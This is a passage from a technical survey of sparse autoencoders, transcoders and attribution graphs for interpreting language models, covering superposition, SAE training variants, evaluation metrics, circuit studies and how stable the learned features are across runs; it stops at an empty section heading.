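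Polysemantic neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Some researchers now dispute how common they are, but in 2022 and 2023 they looked like a major obstacle to explaining language models. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions using only unlabeled activation vectors.

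### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks so small that they could draw the result. They made up the features themselves, so they knew what there was to find. Each input is a list s of feature values, most of them zero and the rest random numbers between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector v with fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

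v = W s

s′ = ReLU(Wᵀ v + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. To estimate the features from v, the transposed matrix Wᵀ is used to measure how far v points in each of these directions, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training reduces the squared differences between s and s′.

One of these networks had five features and only two dimensions. When most features were active in most inputs, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When the features were equally important and each was active in only 5% of inputs, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

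Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart, so the directions interfere. Suppose that each direction has length 1 and that only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the network reads the five features as

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The last four numbers should all be zero. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a slightly negative bias b reduces the positive ones. The network compensates for this bias by making its directions a little longer. When only one feature is active, the encoder therefore detects it with almost no interference from the others.

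When features 1 and 3 are both active, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly in direction 2. The network would then detect feature 2, which is absent, and barely detect features 1 and 3. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only 2.3% of inputs. If each were active half the time, this would happen in 81% of inputs, and storing all five would do more harm than good.

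A network needs the ReLU to gain from storing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely linear network never gains from this, because it cannot filter out even slight interference. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also describes the ReLU as essential. A network may store more features than it has dimensions and still leave some out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies equally important features, distinguishes this partial representation from full representation.

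Language has many rare features. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. This makes superposition plausible in language models, but a toy network with invented features cannot show that it happens there, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the pentagons. If superposition does occur, interference should also affect the weights that connect features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central problem in describing a model's circuits in general, not just for one input.

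### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, so it looks polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating the axes by 45° would give each feature its own neuron. Every neuron in a layer can help represent every input even if there are no more features than dimensions.

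Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. For example, the residual stream has no neurons, but it can contain more features than it has dimensions. Its axes have no special status because no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one by one.

Bricken and colleagues give an example in which training favours a polysemantic neuron. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions even though nothing is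 in superposition.

The Anthropic group had hoped to train language models without superposition, so that their neurons would be easy to interpret. They trained models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time, but these neurons were still polysemantic. They therefore left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations after training.

### Encoding and decoding

An SAE is a separate network with one hidden layer. It trains on activation vectors collected from one place in a frozen language model, such as the residual stream after layer 12, and learns to reproduce each vector:

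h = f(W_E (x − b_D) + b_E)

x′ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activation vector and x′ its reconstruction. The list h contains the values of the latents, which usually far outnumber the dimensions of x. In the simplest version, f is a ReLU, so every latent is either zero or positive. Each column of W_D is one latent's direction. The reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus the constant vector b_D. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary.

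Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ h_i

The second term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the SAE could reproduce x with hundreds of latents active at once, which would be no easier to interpret than x itself. The directions must also have length 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions long.

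For example, suppose an SAE has four latents and its activation vectors have two numbers each. If the constant b_D is (1, 2) and the input x is (4, 6), the encoder starts from x − b_D = (3, 4).

| Latent | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Before ReLU | Value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (2.5, 2.5) | −12.5 | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
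| 4 | (−1, 0) | 0 | −3 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

Only latent 3 is active, and the reconstruction is perfect:

x′ = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 2) = (4, 6)

Latents 1 and 2 could produce the same vector with the values 3 and 4, but the penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ. If vectors like this one are common, training will favour representing them with a single latent.

Latent 1's direction overlaps with (3, 4), but the latent stays at zero because its encoder weights differ from its direction. Bricken and colleagues saw the same thing in their trained SAEs, where latents with similar directions had encoder weights that tilted away from each other.

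Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to more powerful algorithms for finding sparse combinations because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model itself cannot access. Powerful probes face the same objection. An SAE's encoder is built much like the first half of an MLP block, so the model could plausibly extract any feature that the encoder can.

### How the penalty distorts the values

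The L1 penalty also makes the active latents too small, an effect called shrinkage. If λ is 1 in the example, lowering latent 3 from 5 to 4.5 raises the squared error from 0 to 0.25 but reduces the penalty from 5 to 4.5, so the total loss falls from 5 to 4.75. No other value of latent 3 gives a lower loss. With a single latent, the best value under the penalty is λ/2 too low, or zero if the correct value is below λ/2.

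Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the encoder determines both which latents are active and how strong they are, and that only the choice of latents needs a penalty. Their Gated SAE computes a gate of 0 or 1 for each latent, separately from the latent's strength, and penalises only the numbers that determine the gate. In tests on models with up to seven billion weights, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a similarly good reconstruction. In a small blinded study, raters found latents from both kinds of SAE about equally interpretable.

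Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. To measure shrinkage, they kept the same latents active in trained SAEs and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were higher on average than the encoder's for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs. The disadvantage of TopK is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much or little there is to represent.

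JumpReLU SAEs let this number vary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a threshold, below which its value becomes zero and above which it passes unchanged. The penalty depends on how many latents are active and ignores their size:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The penalty for latent 3 in the example is now λ whether its value is 4.5 or 5, so shrinking it from 5 to 4.5 doesn't reduce the penalty. A count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, which is why earlier SAEs penalised the sum instead. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds with an approximate gradient.

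Thresholds also let each latent activate independently of the others, whereas with TopK one latent can push another out of the top k. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK SAE with k = 64 on GPT-4o, then replaced TopK with JumpReLU to compute each latent separately. New variants continue to appear, such as the one in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

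### Dead latents and dictionary size

Some latents go dead during training, meaning they stop responding to any input. With an ordinary ReLU, a dead latent no longer affects the loss, so training cannot revive it. Gao and colleagues found that without preventive measures, up to 90% of latents died, which wasted computation and made reconstructions substantially worse. In one of Anthropic's SAEs, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

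Bricken and colleagues reset the dead latents four times during training, pointing them at activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder weights to equal its direction, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict what the live ones miss. Only 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead.

Nobody knows how many latents an SAE should have. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512 neurons. The larger dictionaries had several narrower latents in place of broad ones. One had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics.

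The L1 penalty may be partly responsible, since it is smaller for one latent for "the in physics" than for one for "the" plus one for physics. But Bricken and colleagues think the model itself may make some of these distinctions. If it represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add its prediction of the words likely to follow "the" to its prediction of the words likely to occur in physics. A combined feature lets it predict the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text more precisely.

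Reconstruction error can't show whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has split activations into useful features, because the error generally falls as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time. It could give every possible activation vector its own latent and reconstruct each one perfectly without explaining anything about them.

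### Naming the latents

Training produces latents that have numbers but no names. Researchers can name a latent by looking at the text that activates it, but the text on which it is most active can be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed with BERT that these top examples can suggest a meaning even for a random direction. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked at text from the whole range of a latent's activations.

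Reading examples for thousands of latents takes too long, so *Towards Monosemanticity* automates the work with a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had developed for neurons. Claude receives 49 short excerpts with the latent's activation marked at each token on a scale from 0 to 9. The excerpts include strong and weak activations, random text, and passages where the most strongly activating words appear in other contexts. Claude then writes a brief description of what the latent responds to. In a new session, it sees only this description and up to 60 new excerpts of nine tokens each, and predicts the activation at every token. The latent's score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the true activations.

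Latents scored significantly better than neurons. Claude also had to judge from the description whether a latent or neuron would make a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The scores have known weaknesses. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" was much too broad, but it scored high under the original method because the score mostly depends on whether the description covers the cases in which the unit is active. This problem gets worse as latents become more specific. Bricken and colleagues' excerpts with the same words in other contexts should catch some of these errors.

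Another difficulty is the choice of test text. A typical latent in the Anthropic SAE was active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens of ordinary text, but far more often in the test excerpts. When the researchers weighted the excerpts to match ordinary text, many scores fell almost to zero. Nearly all the weight went to text where the latent was inactive, so a few false positives could ruin a score.

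The most worrying result is that an SAE trained on a copy of the language model with shuffled weights had a higher median score than one trained on the real model. This was mainly because many of the first SAE's latents responded to a single word, which is easy to describe. However, human ratings and the next-token test favoured the real model. A good score therefore shows that someone can predict when the latent activates from its description, but not that the language model learned anything of interest.

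### Measuring the reconstruction

Researchers usually judge an SAE by three numbers. One is the average number of active latents, called L0. Another is the reconstruction error, which they divide by the error of always predicting the average activation vector, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a constant. To obtain the third, they run the language model with x′ in place of x and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They often express this as a percentage:

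loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the language model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is its loss when the activation is set to zero. If these were 3.0, 3.5 and 8.0, the SAE would have recovered 90% of the loss. Bricken and colleagues' main SAE recovered 79%, and one with 32 times as many latents recovered 94.5%.

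The percentage can make an SAE look better than it is, because setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well in comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2%, but with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By that second measure, which they considered more natural, the information the SAE leaves out matters a great deal to GPT-4's predictions.

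The same reconstruction error can also do more harm in one part of the model than in another. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention and MLP blocks. The relative reconstruction errors were roughly the same, but the residual stream SAEs raised the model's loss more. This is probably because all communication between earlier and later layers passes through the residual stream, while a single block contributes only a small part of it.

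None of the three numbers measures whether people can understand the latents. Gao and colleagues also checked whether single latents matched any of 61 properties with existing labels, such as sentiment or the language of a text. This test takes little compute, but it again depends on someone's list of what the model should represent. In 2024 Lieberum and colleagues still saw no consensus on how to measure quality reliably.

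### From word vectors to GPT-4

Sparse dictionaries are older than Transformers. In 1996 Olshausen and Field proposed learning the dictionary from data, an idea that became influential in image processing. In 2017 Subramanian and colleagues used SPINE, a sparse autoencoder, to turn word2vec's vectors into sparse, more readable ones. Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, so SPINE could not show how a model represents a word in context.

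In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to BERT, using all layers of the residual stream at once. Their work belongs to both lines of research because they studied BERTology's standard model with the kind of method that mechanistic interpretability would soon adopt.

Mechanistic researchers came to SAEs through the toy models of superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture first showed that an SAE could recover known features from artificial data. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues built on this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They reasoned that superposition only works if few features are active at a time, so a few directions should be enough to rebuild each activation vector.

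Bricken and colleagues published their study the following month. They trained SAEs on eight billion activation vectors from the MLP block of a one-layer Transformer with 512 neurons. The SAE they examined most closely had 4,096 latents, including one for Arabic script that no single neuron matched.

One of the researchers rated a total of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The scale went up to 14 and covered how specific an interpretation was, how well it fitted both weak and strong activations, and whether it fitted the tokens that the unit made more likely. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The safeguard against bias was weak because the only rater also helped write the paper, and the comparison left out 460 latents that were dead or almost never active. Still, a gap this large is hard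 to explain by the rater alone, and the automated scores also favored latents.

It was unclear whether the method would be affordable for large models. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 latents for each neuron in a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion weights. They thought training it might cost more than training the language model.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. The number of training tokens needed grew more slowly than the number of latents. For GPT-4, it grew roughly as the number of latents to the power of 0.65, so ten times as many latents required about 4.5 times as many tokens. They also acknowledged that many latents, especially in GPT-4, still responded to unrelated things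 in a large share of randomly chosen examples.

Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024, covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion weights, and a few layers of the 27-billion version. The team covered every layer of the smaller models because tracing a circuit through a model requires latents at every step. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents, though Lieberum and colleagues think that many of these overlap. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and one million latents and was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than a fifth of the computation needed to train GPT-3, and its stored activations took up over 20 million gigabytes. Few university groups had the resources for this, so the team published the SAEs' weights.

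## What have sparse features shown about large language models?

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

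One latent in the largest SAE responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, this latent had the highest average activation every time. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. It responded more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

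Templeton and colleagues tested what such a latent does by clamping it, or holding it at a fixed value whatever the input. When they clamped the bridge latent at ten times its highest recorded value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The demonstration compares single replies with and without the clamp, so it doesn't show what a random direction of the same strength would have done, or whether a direction computed without an SAE, for example from a few sentences about the bridge, would have worked as well. The clamped value is also far outside the normal range, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the latent does in ordinary text.

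The evidence is better for a latent that responded to errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it also responded to division by zero. Clamping it to a high value made the model predict an error message for correct code. When the code did contain an error, clamping the latent to a negative value made the model predict the output of the corrected program. The effects matched the label "code error" in both directions, though again only in selected examples.

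The latents also missed many concepts. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. A concept was more likely to have its own latent if it occurred often in the training text. The team estimated that finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require an SAE with about a billion live latents. The reconstruction can still include a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can specify it together.

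### From latents to circuits

The latents that most affect a model's answer are often not the most active ones. Templeton and colleagues had Claude complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", then ablated each active latent in turn. The five with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active and the California latent the 97th. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. It also covers a single layer, so it can't show how the model gets from Bryant to California.

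For that, researchers need a circuit, a set of connected units that they claim produces the behaviour. They usually evaluate a circuit with two scores. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the agreement gap, M all the units under consideration, and C the circuit. Then m(C) is the value of the measure when researchers ablate everything in M except the circuit, m(M∖C) the value when they ablate only the circuit, and m(∅) the value when they ablate all of M.

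faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

*RelP* (2025) notes that an ideal circuit scores 1 for faithfulness but 0 for completeness. The second score is necessary because a model may do the same work twice. If either of two heads could carry the subject's number alone, a circuit with just one of them might be perfectly faithful, but the model would still choose the right verb if that circuit were removed.

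Ablating the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b cut the gap from 3.48 to 0.76. Yao and colleagues also ablated all the units they had considered, which left a gap of 0.58. Completeness is therefore (0.76 − 0.58) / (3.48 − 0.58), or about 0.06. This is close to ideal, but they had excluded the second head that carries some of the number information. A good score therefore depends partly on which units researchers include in M.

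In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents and tested them on four kinds of subject-verb agreement sentence, using pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. Patching every latent separately would take too long, so they used gradients to estimate each latent's effect and kept those whose effect exceeded a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the circuit larger, so researchers can plot faithfulness against circuit size.

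In sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, some latents detected the subject's number, others detected the start of the clause, and a third group promoted singular or plural verb forms. Someone designing a probe for agreement might not think to label the start of the clause. Crowdworkers found the latents in these circuits easier to interpret than randomly chosen latents, and latents in general easier than neurons. But Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, so the scores don't cover the earliest processing. Yao and colleagues report that these circuits have fewer than 250 units in both Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. However, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found equally sparse circuits made of neurons.

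### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAEs are awkward for tracing connections between latents. One SAE can show which latents are active before an MLP block, and another can show which are active after it. But because the block's neurons are nonlinear, how much one latent contributes to another depends on everything else in the input.

A transcoder learns to reproduce a block's output from its input through sparse latents, so it replaces the block instead of describing the activations on either side. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace paths through a model, adding up the contributions of all paths that start at a given latent.

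Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

y′(l) = Σ W(k→l) · a(k), summed over all layers k up to l

Here a(k) contains the values of the latents at layer k, W(k→l) contains their output directions for layer l, and y′(l) is the estimate of layer l's MLP output. A single cross-layer latent can represent a feature that persists through ten layers, where ordinary transcoders might need ten latents in a row, so the circuit is shorter.

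A replacement model uses these latents in place of all the MLP blocks. The best replacement model for a small 18-layer Transformer chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.

An error rate of 50% is far too high for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, and they fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The error terms guarantee that the local model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

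With everything else fixed, the latents affect one another linearly, and the researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a latent s to a later latent t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the first latent's value and w(s→t) measures how well its output matches what the second one responds to. Suppose the first latent has the value 3 and the output direction (0.6, 0.8), while the second, at the same token, has the encoder weights (2, 1). Leaving normalisation aside, w is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the edge is 6. If the only other edge into the second latent is −1, its value before the threshold is 5. Between different tokens, w also includes the attention weight and the matrix of the head that moves the information.

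The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, and hundreds of nodes often remain. People then group latents with related meanings by hand, which is a subjective step.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or memorised the answer from similar sentences.

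In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas latents and this group then activated latents that promote "Austin". The Dallas latents also connected directly to the Austin latents, so the model apparently used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the original model by pushing groups of latents to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made the model answer with something other than a capital.

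In such experiments, the researchers hold the activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the direct effects below that layer match the graph by construction. The researchers therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

In their best test of this kind, they swapped one state for another. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the latents for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A probe could have shown that "Texas" was readable from the activations, but the swap shows that the model can use the state to choose the capital. In some other swaps, where the replacement was not a US state, they had to activate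 the new latents more strongly.

The result doesn't seem to be unique to Claude. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found very similar circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, though in both cases people interpreted the graphs by hand.

### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". When they activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the new line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some plans.

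For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. Replacing it with the latent for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This supports the latent's label better than more sums would have, because the citation contains no explicit addition.

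These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases their explanations cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### What the graphs leave out

Because the method fixes the attention weights, a graph can show what a head moved from one token to another but not why it attended there. When Claude gave the opposite of "small" in French, an important part of the process seemed to work by changing where heads attend, and the graph missed it. This would be a serious gap for the agreement test. A graph for "The keys to the cabinet" might show a head taking the plural from "keys", but the main puzzle is why it attends to "keys" and not to "cabinet". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues,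 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention weights through interactions between latents and include them in the graphs.

Another gap comes from the error terms, which contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Researchers cannot interpret these terms, and they cannot trace what caused them because no edges lead into them. If a large share of the influence on an answer comes from error terms, researchers can see from the graph how incomplete the explanation is, but not what is missing.

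### Parts of speech in sparse latents

Researchers have also used SAEs to revisit questions from BERTology. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether parts of speech have their own latents. They ran about 14,000 English sentences through Llama 3 8B and encoded the layer 30 activations with an SAE that has 131,072 latents. For each of 17 parts of speech, they trained a linear probe on the latents and ranked the latents by their weight in the probe. They then counted how many of the top-ranked latents were needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the words in that class.

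Every part of speech needed more than one latent, with 34 for nouns, 60 for proper nouns and 16 for prepositions. Together, the groups contained 498 different latents, 12% of which belonged to more than one part of speech. A classifier using only these 498 labelled about 88% of words correctly. When the researchers replaced half of them with random latents, accuracy fell to 69%. When they gave each word a random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, the classifier reached 54%, so memorising words can't explain the whole score.

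The latents' 88% accuracy was below the 92% of a probe on the model's ordinary activation vectors at the same layer. It was the same as a probe's accuracy on the word vectors from before the first layer, which represent each word without its context. In simple test sentences such as "There is a dog", the right group responded to 94% of the words, but wrong groups often responded too, so only 19% of all the groups' responses were correct. Bondielli and colleagues think that small classes such as determiners need few latents mainly because they contain few words, which would mean that the latents track particular words instead of an abstract category.

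Unlike older probing, the study breaks the information down into units that researchers can inspect one by one. The number of latents in the groups changed little with depth, from 530 at layer 2 to 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30. But nobody intervened on the latents, so it is still unclear whether Llama uses them.

### An agreement circuit during training

Yao and colleagues did intervene, but without using an SAE. They analysed the finished Pythia-1b and also tracked agreement through its training and through ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m. At each stage, they ranked the neurons at the subject by the neuron's value times its estimated influence on the agreement gap. They calculated this influence while holding the model's nonlinear parts fixed, much as in an attribution graph. Then they looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that scored at least 50% on both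 ablation and patching.

The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the smaller models chose the right verb for both sentences of a pair in 96.9% of cases (the median over ten runs). The circuit kept changing after that, and in most runs the number of neurons it needed fell until about halfway through training, though not always steadily. Pythia-1b needed 42 neurons at the subject at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In all the models, the three most important heads at the end of training were not the same three as at step 2,000. When the head in layer 13 took over in Pythia-1b, many of the same neurons remained important and began to work through it.

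Probing studies usually examine a finished model, and testing the model's output at the two stages would have shown little change. A probe for number at the last token might also have scored well at both stages, since a head moved that information there each time. Researchers had to intervene on individual heads to show that the information's route had changed.

The study also narrows down where the number information is within the main head of the fully trained Pythia-1b, which produces a 256-dimensional vector. Patching a single direction in that vector caused 71% of the change that swapping the whole sentence would have caused, compared with 68% for patching the entire head. Patching the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. To find this direction, the researchers had to train a separate method on labelled sentence pairs, much as they would have trained a probe.

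Pythia-1b's accuracy on agreement fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end of training, and the circuit does not explain why. The fully trained model's errors were in sentences with agreement attractors, but Yao and colleagues call the decline somewhat mysterious.

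## Are the features the model's own or products of the method?

The nodes for Texas and for state capitals in the Dallas attribution graph are latents of a second network, so they may not be the parts Claude itself computes with. Training the second network again might have produced different ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that latents would have to be unique, complete and atomic to be the model's own units. This means that every attempt would find the same latents, none would be missing, and none could be divided further. SAEs can be useful without meeting this standard, but researchers who claim to have found "the features of the model" need latents that come close to it.

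### Different starting points

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness directly. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160m. Both received the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Latents have no fixed order, so an algorithm paired them one to one in the way that made the pairs as similar as possible on average, once by their encoder weights and once by their directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

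By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160m, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Unmatched latents tended to be harder to describe, but some had very good descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a clear label does not guarantee that a second SAE would contain the same latent.

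The overlap depends on how researchers train the SAE. It fell as the number of latents grew, rose with longer training, and was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about TopK and report a consistency of 0.80 on language model activations. But their figure is the average similarity of matched latents, not the share that match well. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold.

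Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are the model's own, either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs that differed in the amount of training data rather than in their starting points. For Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but the two shared only 2% of their latents. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens shared 29% with the 500-million-token SAE.

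Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to these findings in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because the study compared only the latents' directions and its SAEs had 16,384 latents. The unstable latents were also less important. Removing them did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many because unstable latents are active less often. Of the descriptions of unstable latents, 39% mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable ones.

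The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace. For example, three latents whose directions are 120° apart in a plane can rebuild any vector in that plane, even though their activations can't be negative. If another SAE happens to learn the same arrangement turned by 60°, it can rebuild the same vectors, but each of its directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest direction in the first SAE.

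So seed dependence is not just noise, and the stable latents are more likely to reflect something in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues also used this to build more stable SAEs. They pooled the latents of several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and trained briefly from there. The resulting SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. But a latent can be stable because the text, architecture and training method are the same in every run, so stability alone can't show that the model uses it.

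### Larger dictionaries

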